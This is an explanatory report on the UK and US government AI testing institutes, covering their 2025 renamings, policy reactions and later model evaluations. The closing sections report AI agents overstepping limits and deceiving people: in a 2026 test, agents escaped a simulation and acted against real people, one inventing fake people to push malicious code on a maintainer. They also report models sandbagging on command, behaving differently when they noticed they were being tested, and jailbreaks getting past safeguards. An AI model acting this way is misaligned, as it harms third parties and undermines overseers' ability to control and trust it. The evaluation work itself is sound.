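# What survived of government AI safety work after the 2025 renamings

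## What were the government AI safety institutes, and when were they renamed?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and supports research on making them safer. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded one in November 2023, and other countries followed. The British government removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the American government did the same in June. Many people who worry about the risks of AI took the changes as evidence that governments would not restrain AI developers. Whether they were right also depends on what work the institutes do, who receives their findings and what power the institutes have to act on them, because each of these can change independently of the others and of the name.

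### How the institutes began

The British body is the older of the two. It started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and within months became the Frontier AI Taskforce. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) On 26 October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that an AI Safety Institute (AISI) would replace the Taskforce, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then science secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on 2 November, at the close of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

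After that early change of name, AISI kept the Taskforce's safety research and its testing of models. Finding uses for AI in public services and building up the country's own AI capabilities stayed with AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out this division. It gave AISI the mission of "minimising surprise" from rapid advances in AI and three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

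Ministers gave two reasons in the founding document for government to do this work itself. Most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them, and nobody outside could check the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, that only governments hold. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave a broader reason, the Collingridge dilemma. A government that waits until it understands a new technology may find that the technology has spread too far to control easily, and testing models early helps it learn sooner.

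The founding document also defined the two contested terms. "AI safety" meant understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. "AI security" meant, much more narrowly, protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. The UK government included both in AISI's remit from the start, before "security" replaced "safety" in the institute's name in 2025.

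The American institute, US AISI, dates from the same week. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. In the UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said the two institutes would work "in lockstep" to develop safety standards, build the capacity to test advanced models and share information. Standards had a larger place in the American plan than in the British one, as one would expect of a body inside NIST. US AISI became what Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) calls "a testing ground of sorts" for new models, and politicians of both parties thought it important.

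### The risks and the research

AISI's first list of testing priorities had four parts. Testers would examine abilities that could help someone do harm, such as skill in cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. They would study effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democratic institutions. They would also try to break the safeguards companies put around their models and look for signs of a possible loss of control.

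Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. AISI's founders wanted to watch for systems that could deceive human operators, make working copies of themselves without help, and adapt to human attempts to intervene. In its launch announcement, the UK government listed risks ranging from everyday harms like misinformation to a complete loss of control, which it called the "most unlikely but extreme risk".

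Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is difficult because developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on examples and rewards, not by writing it line by line, and a model that earns its rewards by pleasing its graders can look just like one that has learned to be honest.

Interpretability is research on how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and no engineer chose what each of them does. Researchers look for patterns among them that correspond to a concept, a plan or a step of reasoning. They hope to one day detect deception this way before it shows in the model's answers.

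Testing is separate from both. A test can show that a model can plan a cyberattack, but it doesn't explain how the model does so or make the model less likely to help an attacker.

### How a government tests a model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. The details vary by model, but the usual sequence is as follows.

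1. The company gives the institute access to the unreleased model. It does so under a voluntary agreement, a memorandum that sets terms for access without legally binding the company to provide it. AISI started with something looser still. Leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the Taskforce, and the government wrote in 2023 that it would seek the same for AISI.

2. Testers run the model through a set of prepared tasks and score the results. A task might be a batch of hard biology questions, a practice computer network to break into, or a program to write without human help. A score means little by itself, so testers compare it with the scores of earlier models or of human experts.

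3. Specialists then probe the model by hand. A biologist can ask follow-up questions that no prepared test contains, and notice when a fluent answer would fail in a real laboratory. Other experts attack the safeguards, trying to extract answers that the model ought to refuse. AISI planned for attacks on whole systems as well as closer study of single safeguards.

4. The institute reports what it found to the company. The company may repair a weakness, add a safeguard, postpone the launch, or carry on as planned.

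5. Sometimes the institute publishes a version of its findings. The UK government promised to share results where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", which left AISI a good deal of room to keep them private. There are fair reasons for some secrecy. A full account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model would itself be useful to an attacker.

Even a well-run evaluation can miss things, because it records only what the model did in response to particular testers' prompts. A more skilful user may later get more out of the same model. AISI's founders said that evaluators tend to underestimate what a system can do, and listed this as a research problem. They also warned that tests might never establish that a safeguard works. For that reason, AISI would not certify any system as "safe".

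Neither institute could block a release. At AISI's launch, ministers promised to make sure that AI developers were "not marking their own homework". AISI could evaluate developers' models, but its founding document described it as "not a regulator", gave it no responsibility for decisions about launching a model, and defined an evaluation as something other than a pass/fail test. US AISI also lacked direct regulatory authority, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry from the EA Crux Project. If testers at either institute found something alarming, they could try to persuade the company, or warn ministers and legislators who had powers of their own. These limits existed before the institutes were renamed, which matters for judging what the later changes took away.

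### Where things stood at the end of 2024

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was the first of the institutes to start work. In its third progress report, written almost eight months after the Taskforce began operating, AISI announced that it had started pre-deployment testing on advanced systems. Geoffrey Irving, later its chief scientist, recalled in *Why I joined AISI* that when he arrived from Google DeepMind in April 2024, most of the technical work was measuring worrying capabilities and checking safeguards. He asked what was left for him to do, and filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent much of his time on "safety cases" for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Irving wanted to map out such arguments for models too weak to do severe harm and for models strong enough that misalignment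 would be a serious concern.

Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute* summarises evaluations from April 2024 in which frontier models managed cybersecurity tasks of intermediate difficulty and showed PhD-level knowledge of biology. Basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, got past the safeguards.

The American institute gained formal access to companies' models in August 2024, when it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers. The agreements covered major new models both before and after public release.

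The American and British institutes began testing models together soon afterwards. They started with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in what the EA Crux Project lists as the first joint evaluation by the two governments. They then tested o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Both evaluations covered biology, cyberattack skills and software development. The institutes tested the models before the companies released them and published the reports after release, in November and December 2024.

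An international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, hosted by the US Commerce and State Departments. The network included more than ten countries, according to Longterm Wiki.

At the end of 2024, Britain's AISI had a much larger testing budget than US AISI, although most of the leading AI companies were in the United States. The British government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and promised to keep AISI's annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed that much. Longterm Wiki gives an annual budget of £50 million and about 30 technical staff. The headcount appears beside results from April 2024, so it may well be too low for the end of that year. AISI also had priority access to publicly funded supercomputers, which it needed to run large models.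 For US AISI, the EA Crux Project gives an initial budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 outside members, including major AI companies. It is unclear how many people that budget paid for. Both sets of figures come from wikis and are best taken as orders of magnitude, but the gap is so wide that moderate errors would not change which budget was larger.

### The names and their dates

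The UK government's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. The official register of public bodies gives the old institute's closing date as 14 February 2025 and the reason as "changed name".

In the United States a different name circulated first. On 29 May 2025 Axios reported that US AISI would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, which would have kept the contested word. The Commerce Department's announcement of 3 June, which Longterm Wiki's *Renamed to Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* reproduces, had another name. The new centre remained part of NIST, as its acting director, Burkhardt (2025), confirmed in *NIST Announcements* a week later. (Canada has an AI safety institute with the same initials, CAISI. It is a separate body.)

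On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The latest American name followed that order and was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

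| Country | Official name | Short form | In use from | In use until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | – | April 2023 | 2023 |
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | – | 2023 | 2 November 2023 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | AISI | 2 November 2023 | 14 February 2025 |
| UK | AI Security Institute | AISI | 14 February 2025 | Current in December 2026 |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | US AISI | November 2023 | June 2025 |
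| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISI | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | CAISSI | Autumn 2026 (by 12 October) | Current in December 2026 |

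## What did the 2025 renamings change on paper, and how were they read?

On paper, the British government removed bias from AISI's remit and gave the institute closer ties to the interior ministry and the military. The American government kept its institute's tests and voluntary agreements but narrowed the range of risks to test for. It also gave the institute the new job of resisting foreign regulation of American AI. Neither institute had ever had the power to block a model's release, so the renamings did not take that power away.

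### The British texts

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government published the details the same day in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

Ministers gave AISI a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. They also gave it closer ties with defence and national security bodies, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Neither crime nor national security was completely new to AISI. In 2023 the UK government had already put cybercrime and weapons on the first list of things to test for.

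Ministers also announced that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This was a real cut to its work on bias, since the 2023 list had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the government had suggested that AISI might build tools to check training data for bias. But nobody had given AISI work on freedom of speech. The closest item on the 2023 list was disinformation, which ministers did not mention in the 2025 press release. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, that AISI had explicitly given up on disinformation too, but that goes further than the press release does.

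Officially, the work on bias moved elsewhere. In a letter to a House of Commons committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department would address bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance (checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly). A critic quoted by the trade publication UKAuthority was still "deeply concerned", and pointed out that the government had earlier committed to tackling these harms through AISI.

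AISI also changed the wording on its website, according to Politico findings cited in *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy. AISI replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models. It deleted references to unequal outcomes and to harming individual welfare. It also replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". That last edit seems to me the most telling, because accountability, unlike safety, concerns who gets to check the companies and the government.

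Loss of control stayed in the mandate, although ministers left it out of the press release. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the time that the institute still took seriously the problem of keeping oversight and control of "AGI-like systems", meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. Kyle then included the subject in his letter, where he cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kyle (2025) added in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, that AISI would be "critical to this mission".

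Kyle's wording was vaguer than the 2023 text. He named a possibility but set no tasks, while the 2023 text had named particular abilities to test for, including using AI to build more powerful AI, which might lead to very rapid progress. The AI Security Institute evidently did not take his vagueness as an instruction to stop. It later listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, with autonomy including the ability of AI systems to do their own AI research.

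Kyle also said that AISI's work "won't change", and that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. This is wrong about the mandate, which had included bias. It is more plausible as a description of how the testers spent their time, because the joint British and American tests of late 2024 did not cover bias.

In the February texts, Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one that anyone can download and run. AISI's remit had included open models since 2023, so the new part was the emphasis on where a model came from. Kyle wrote that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to examine models from every country.

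### The American texts

For the United States, the best text from before the renaming is the strategic vision for US AISI that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, published in May 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the vision rests on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The text from after the renaming is the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which Raimondo's successor issued on 3 June.

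| Task | US AISI, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Testing | Test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks" | Lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Guidelines | Write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing risks | Write guidelines on measuring and improving security; help industry develop voluntary standards |
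| Foreign models | Not listed | Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems; compare their abilities with American ones |
| Partners | Industry, civil society, foreign institutes | Industry, the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, intelligence agencies |
| Work abroad | Help build a global network of safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |

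The change from "potential and emerging" to "demonstrable" risks matters most for loss of control. A tester can demonstrate today that a model helps with a cyberattack. Demonstrating that a future model would escape human control is much harder, and conclusive proof might come too late to be useful. Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He introduced them with "such as", so CAISI had room to study other things, but he did not mention human control of AI anywhere. The closest he came was asking CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, which concerns sabotage by a foreign state rather than a model that goes wrong on its own.

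Lutnick did not mention testing before release either. But he kept the voluntary agreements through which US AISI had gained access to unreleased models, so the omission is weak evidence that such testing would end.

The last row of the table is the clearest departure. It is odd to ask a testing body to lobby against other countries' laws. Lutnick justified the change by saying that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This explanation doesn't fit the history well, since US AISI had never regulated anyone.

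"Innovation", on the other hand, was a word NIST already used to describe US AISI's work. In August 2024 NIST (2024) described the institute's job as developing tests and guidelines to "help accelerate safe AI innovation". In the 2025 renaming, the Commerce Department put "innovation" in the institute's name and dropped "safe".

The US centre nearly kept "safety" in its name too, as the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of the people who told Axios about that plan in late May had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. If that is right, officials had decided to continue most of the work before they settled on the name. It is unclear from the Axios report whether the draft already included the task of opposing foreign regulation, which would also count as "engaging internationally".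 US AISI's consortium of outside members also kept "Safety" in its name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, as MeriTalk reported.

### Why the new names looked ominous

The British renaming came during a bad fortnight for people who worry about AI. President Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, though this did not abolish US AISI. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. Laurie Locascio, the director of its parent agency, NIST, had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head.

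The administration then cancelled US AISI's trip to the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration also cancelled the plans of other Commerce and Homeland Security officials, so the decision was less of a snub to the institute than it seemed. But the American delegation still lacked the government's own testers.

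Vice President J.D. Vance led the delegation. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the audience on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He wanted AI free of "ideological bias" and of limits on free speech. He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and he promised to keep dangerous AI capabilities from adversaries. Bias and free speech were the two subjects the British government disowned three days later. Lutnick repeated Vance's complaint about foreign regulation in his list of tasks in June.

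Vance did add that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window", but few people remembered the caveat. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a friendly commentary in the conservative Daily Signal, quotes it.

Journalists immediately connected Vance's speech with the British renaming. Axios (2025) broke the news of the new British name on 13 February and said it mattered because the United States was moving away from safety as a primary goal. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the edits to AISI's website matched themes in the speech. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported signs that Britain would pursue "unfettered innovation" as the United States was doing, partly because both countries had refused to sign the Paris declaration. But the prime minister's office had said that the declaration did too little about national security and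 the harder questions of AI governance, a reason that points away from unfettered innovation.

On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those still on probation. Most of US AISI's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, and Meyer wrote that the cuts "may prove fatal". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. But at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier, Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists and asked for a "light-touch" approach built on standards, like the one the government uses in cybersecurity. He ordered something close to this in June.

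Whitford (2025) reports in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that in April, Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI began to reach government scientists and their outside partners. NIST had asked such partners in 2023 to bring expertise in "responsible AI", so some of them now had reason to wonder which parts of their research were still welcome.

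The institute survived the mass firing. By the end of May, Axios had reported that it had "narrowly" dodged major cuts, though the administration was still proposing to shrink NIST's budget.

### Two readings of the change

Critics had different fears. Carvao (2025) made the general case in a July opinion piece that the new American name marked "a deeper change in national priorities". He thought Lutnick had moved the institute from a vision built around long-term risk and public accountability to a competing one built around innovation, speed and global competition. The table above, especially its last row, gives his argument a fair amount of support.

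Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more worried about military use than about the new name. In her statement on the British change, she took the defence partnership as a sign that the government wanted to use frontier models for national security, and warned that such models can leak sensitive data and open new routes for cyberattacks. She feared that AISI would check them superficially and give them a "clean chit" before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept well apart from industry partnerships. Her concern was understandable, since the press release announcing AISI's new name also announced a government agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, although a different government unit had negotiated it.

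People worried about AI catastrophe wrote more about the Paris summit than about the renamings. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI risk closely, is probably the fullest pessimistic account from that month, and it does not discuss the renaming. Mowshowitz wrote that hopes for international coordination were "utterly collapsing" and that the Trump administration meant to speed up the very thing that could kill everyone. He thought it might already be too late for federal regulation. If Washington did act, he expected it to do so after a new crisis, and probably not wisely. He allowed, though, that governments might reverse course, "potentially in quite a hurry".

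He quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who had hoped that the summits would lead to binding commitments and felt that Paris had "slammed the brakes". When Ó hÉigeartaigh heard that Kyle planned to force companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, he joked that he took back every mean thing he had said about the UK. Transformer quotes a Times report from the weekend before the renaming, in which Kyle confirmed that he would make the voluntary agreements mandatory. Kyle did not repeat this in the press release, the letter or the statement, and for anyone who cares mainly about restraint, that omission was a bigger loss than the removal of "safety" from the institute's name.

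Transformer read the British renaming the opposite way, arguing that the government was refocusing AISI on catastrophic risks rather than abandoning them. It thought the new name was mostly an attempt to please Trump. But it also thought the split between safety and AI ethics was overdue, because Republicans who disliked the work on bias would otherwise end the work on catastrophic risks too. I find this persuasive for Britain, where Hogarth and Kyle both made a point of keeping loss of control on the agenda. It fits the American case less well, because Lutnick did not do the same.

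The main defender of the American renaming was Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's press release, quotes him as welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He had responded similarly to the British renaming in February, saying, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

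Carson and Carvao were partly comparing CAISI with different things. Carson had spent February arguing that cuts at NIST would be "a gift to China", and next to an institute with most of its staff fired, CAISI looked like a rescue. Carvao compared it with the institute that Raimondo had described. As an advocate who wanted Congress to fund CAISI, Carson also had some reason to speak well of it, and went on to say that lawmakers still had to give it "sufficient resources and authority".

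### What each reading predicted

Few of these writers made forecasts that one could score. Still, their readings imply different things about what the two governments would do next.

| What to check | If priorities had changed | If the core mission had continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before release | Testers see fewer unreleased American models and turn to Chinese ones | Companies go on submitting their leading models |
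| Loss of control and alignment | Money moves to crime, defence and cybersecurity | Governments go on paying for this research |
| Independence | Testers clear models quickly and avoid embarrassing partners | Testers report serious weaknesses, including in American models |
| Access to results | Security agencies learn more and the public learns less | The institutes go on publishing findings |
| Power | Testing stays voluntary, and Washington opposes stricter laws abroad | No clear prediction |

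The last row has a gap because an institute's survival is weak evidence of its power. An institute that carried on exactly as in 2024 would still be unable to stop a model release. MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University, wrote after the Paris summit that the world needs AI testing institutions "under whatever name", and that the next thing to watch was whether US AISI survived. It did, in the sense that NIST still had a body that tested models. This is evidence against predictions that the institute would die in 2025, but not against the pessimists' central claim that governments would not restrain AI developers.

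Mowshowitz's post set out four conditions for relying on companies' voluntary commitments: only a few companies matter and others can hold them responsible, those companies are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and somebody can and would step in before things get out of control. In February 2025 he thought only the first more or less held. Testing by AISI and CAISI could help with the third. Whatever the institutes are called, the fourth depends on ministers, Congress and the White House.

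## Did the British institute go on testing models before release?

AISI went on testing unreleased models after the British government renamed it in February 2025, and it kept studying loss of control as well as misuse. But companies still chose whether to give it access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. AISI regained access in October.

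### Which models AISI tested

The clearest public evidence of continued pre-release testing dates from November 2025, nine months after the renaming. The AI Security Institute reported then on a search for misalignment in three Anthropic models, including a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. By late October 2026, the institute's publications index included reports on models from five developers.

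| Published | Models | Developer | What AISI tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Signs of misalignment |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Cyberattack skills |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Cyberattack skills |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Cyberattack skills, compared with closed models |
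| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Cyberattack skills, jointly with CAISI |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, OpenAI | Cyberattack skills, in a test that went wrong |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

These are publication dates. As in 2024, the testing may have come before a model's launch and the report after it.

No Google model appears in the index, although AISI and Google DeepMind expanded their partnership with a new research memorandum in December 2025. AISI may well have tested Google's models without publishing the results. In May 2026, AISI also reached an agreement with Microsoft that covers tests of high-risk abilities and of safeguards.

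Testers usually reach a model through an API, which lets them send it tasks while the company keeps the model itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in an appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that "in some cases" it gets this access before public release, or with safeguards that differ from those on the public version. It often cannot retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities, which is one reason it thinks it may underestimate them.

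AISI did not say how many cases it meant by "in some cases", but the early tests were evidently more than a formality. The opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the ministry's annual accounts for 2025–26 as evidence that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations.

### What the tests found

Until December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report was AISI's first public account of what it had found in two years of testing. The UK government said it published the report to strengthen transparency and improve public understanding.

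AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. For the report, it concentrated on models that companies had released between 2022 and October 2025. Some tests were questions that a computer could mark. In others, models wrote long laboratory instructions or worked on their own inside simulated computer networks. AISI also ran trials with human volunteers. It normally tested each model on each task ten times and averaged the success rate. Most of its charts show the best score any model had reached by each date, so a weak new model does not lower the line.

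| Area | What AISI measured | Earlier | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Self-replication | Success on simplified steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

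In 2025, AISI also first saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task, the kind that usually requires more than ten years of human experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. Models still struggled with long attacks. In one simulated network with nine targets, AISI reported results for the first three, and models seldom reached the second or third.

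The biology questions were so hard that experts scored only 38%, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. The volunteer trials matter more, because a good score on questions does not prove that a model would help an amateur in practice. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. The uncertainty was wide (2.8 to 7.9 times), but even the low end is a large effect. AISI added that novices with a model's help could succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory, but gave no figures.

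AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. Some systems' safeguards had become much harder to get past, at least for biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards and more than seven hours for another that came out six months later. Simple attacks still worked on other recent systems. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much effort each company had put into safeguards.

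The chapter on society is less alarming. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. In another survey of nearly 2,500 voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI then ran an experiment in which chatbots and ordinary web searches improved the accuracy of people's political beliefs by almost exactly the same amount. Its work on persuasion was more worrying, because techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fortune's claim that AISI had given up on disinformation was therefore wrong.

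Some of the figures were soon out of date. By May 2026 AISI was reporting that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than before. By then GPT-5.5 had become the second model to carry out one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

AISI also found two problems with its own measurements that summer. First, tests run with little computing power can miss abilities that appear only when a model has more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." Second, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating can make a model look stronger than it is.

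### One evaluation from start to finish

In July 2026 AISI published an estimate of how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones in cyberattack skills. A company can monitor the users of a closed model, ban some of them, or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The lag is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without those safeguards.

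The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test, run mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It found GLM-5.2 to be the most cyber-capable open model at the time.

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen required only a general technical background, 25 were at apprentice level, 19 required several years of professional experience, and eight required at least ten years. The model had five attempts at each task, with a limit on how much text it could process per attempt. Its score was its average success rate.

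The testers converted scores into months by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the time between the two release dates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, did about as well as a closed model that was five months older.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimated that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. The testers ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It finished level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. AISI could not tell whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at sustaining a long plan.

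From these results AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The trend is plausible but less firm than the headline suggests, for three reasons:

- On the long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. Its lag on that test was therefore longer than the headline range.

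- The earlier figure of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check how comparable the two ranges are.

- AISI matched the open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. It cautioned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match those.

CAISI, the American centre, reached a compatible estimate using a different method. It judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities, not just its cyber abilities, to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

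The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

AISI reported no response from Z.ai. It had run the model without going through the company, which by then could have done little about the copies already in circulation. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but asking again was enough to overcome the refusal. AISI therefore addressed its conclusion to the people who defend computer networks and told them they had only a short time to prepare.

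### Is loss of control still on the agenda?

AISI has continued to study loss of control under its new name, and its Trends Report has a chapter on the subject. Part of that chapter covers the self-replication tasks in the table above. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in the real world at that point.

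The chapter also covers "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models could do this when told to. To see whether they also did it unprompted, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past test runs and found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming. The search would have missed a model that kept such reasoning out of its written notes, so the result is only partly reassuring. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

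In 2026 AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and whether agents could break out of the sealed environments used for testing. It also examined the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. None of this work would be an obvious priority for an institute focused only on criminals and hostile states.

AISI's most vivid evidence came by accident, from a hacking challenge it set seven models on simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. It gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off some of the companies' filters to see the models' full capabilities. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. In 10 of the runs, an agent had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

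The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

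AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Some of the instructions were faulty and misled agents into thinking they could not solve the challenge within its rules. But faulty instructions cannot fully explain what happened, because in other runs an agent had everything it needed and still went beyond what it had been told to do.

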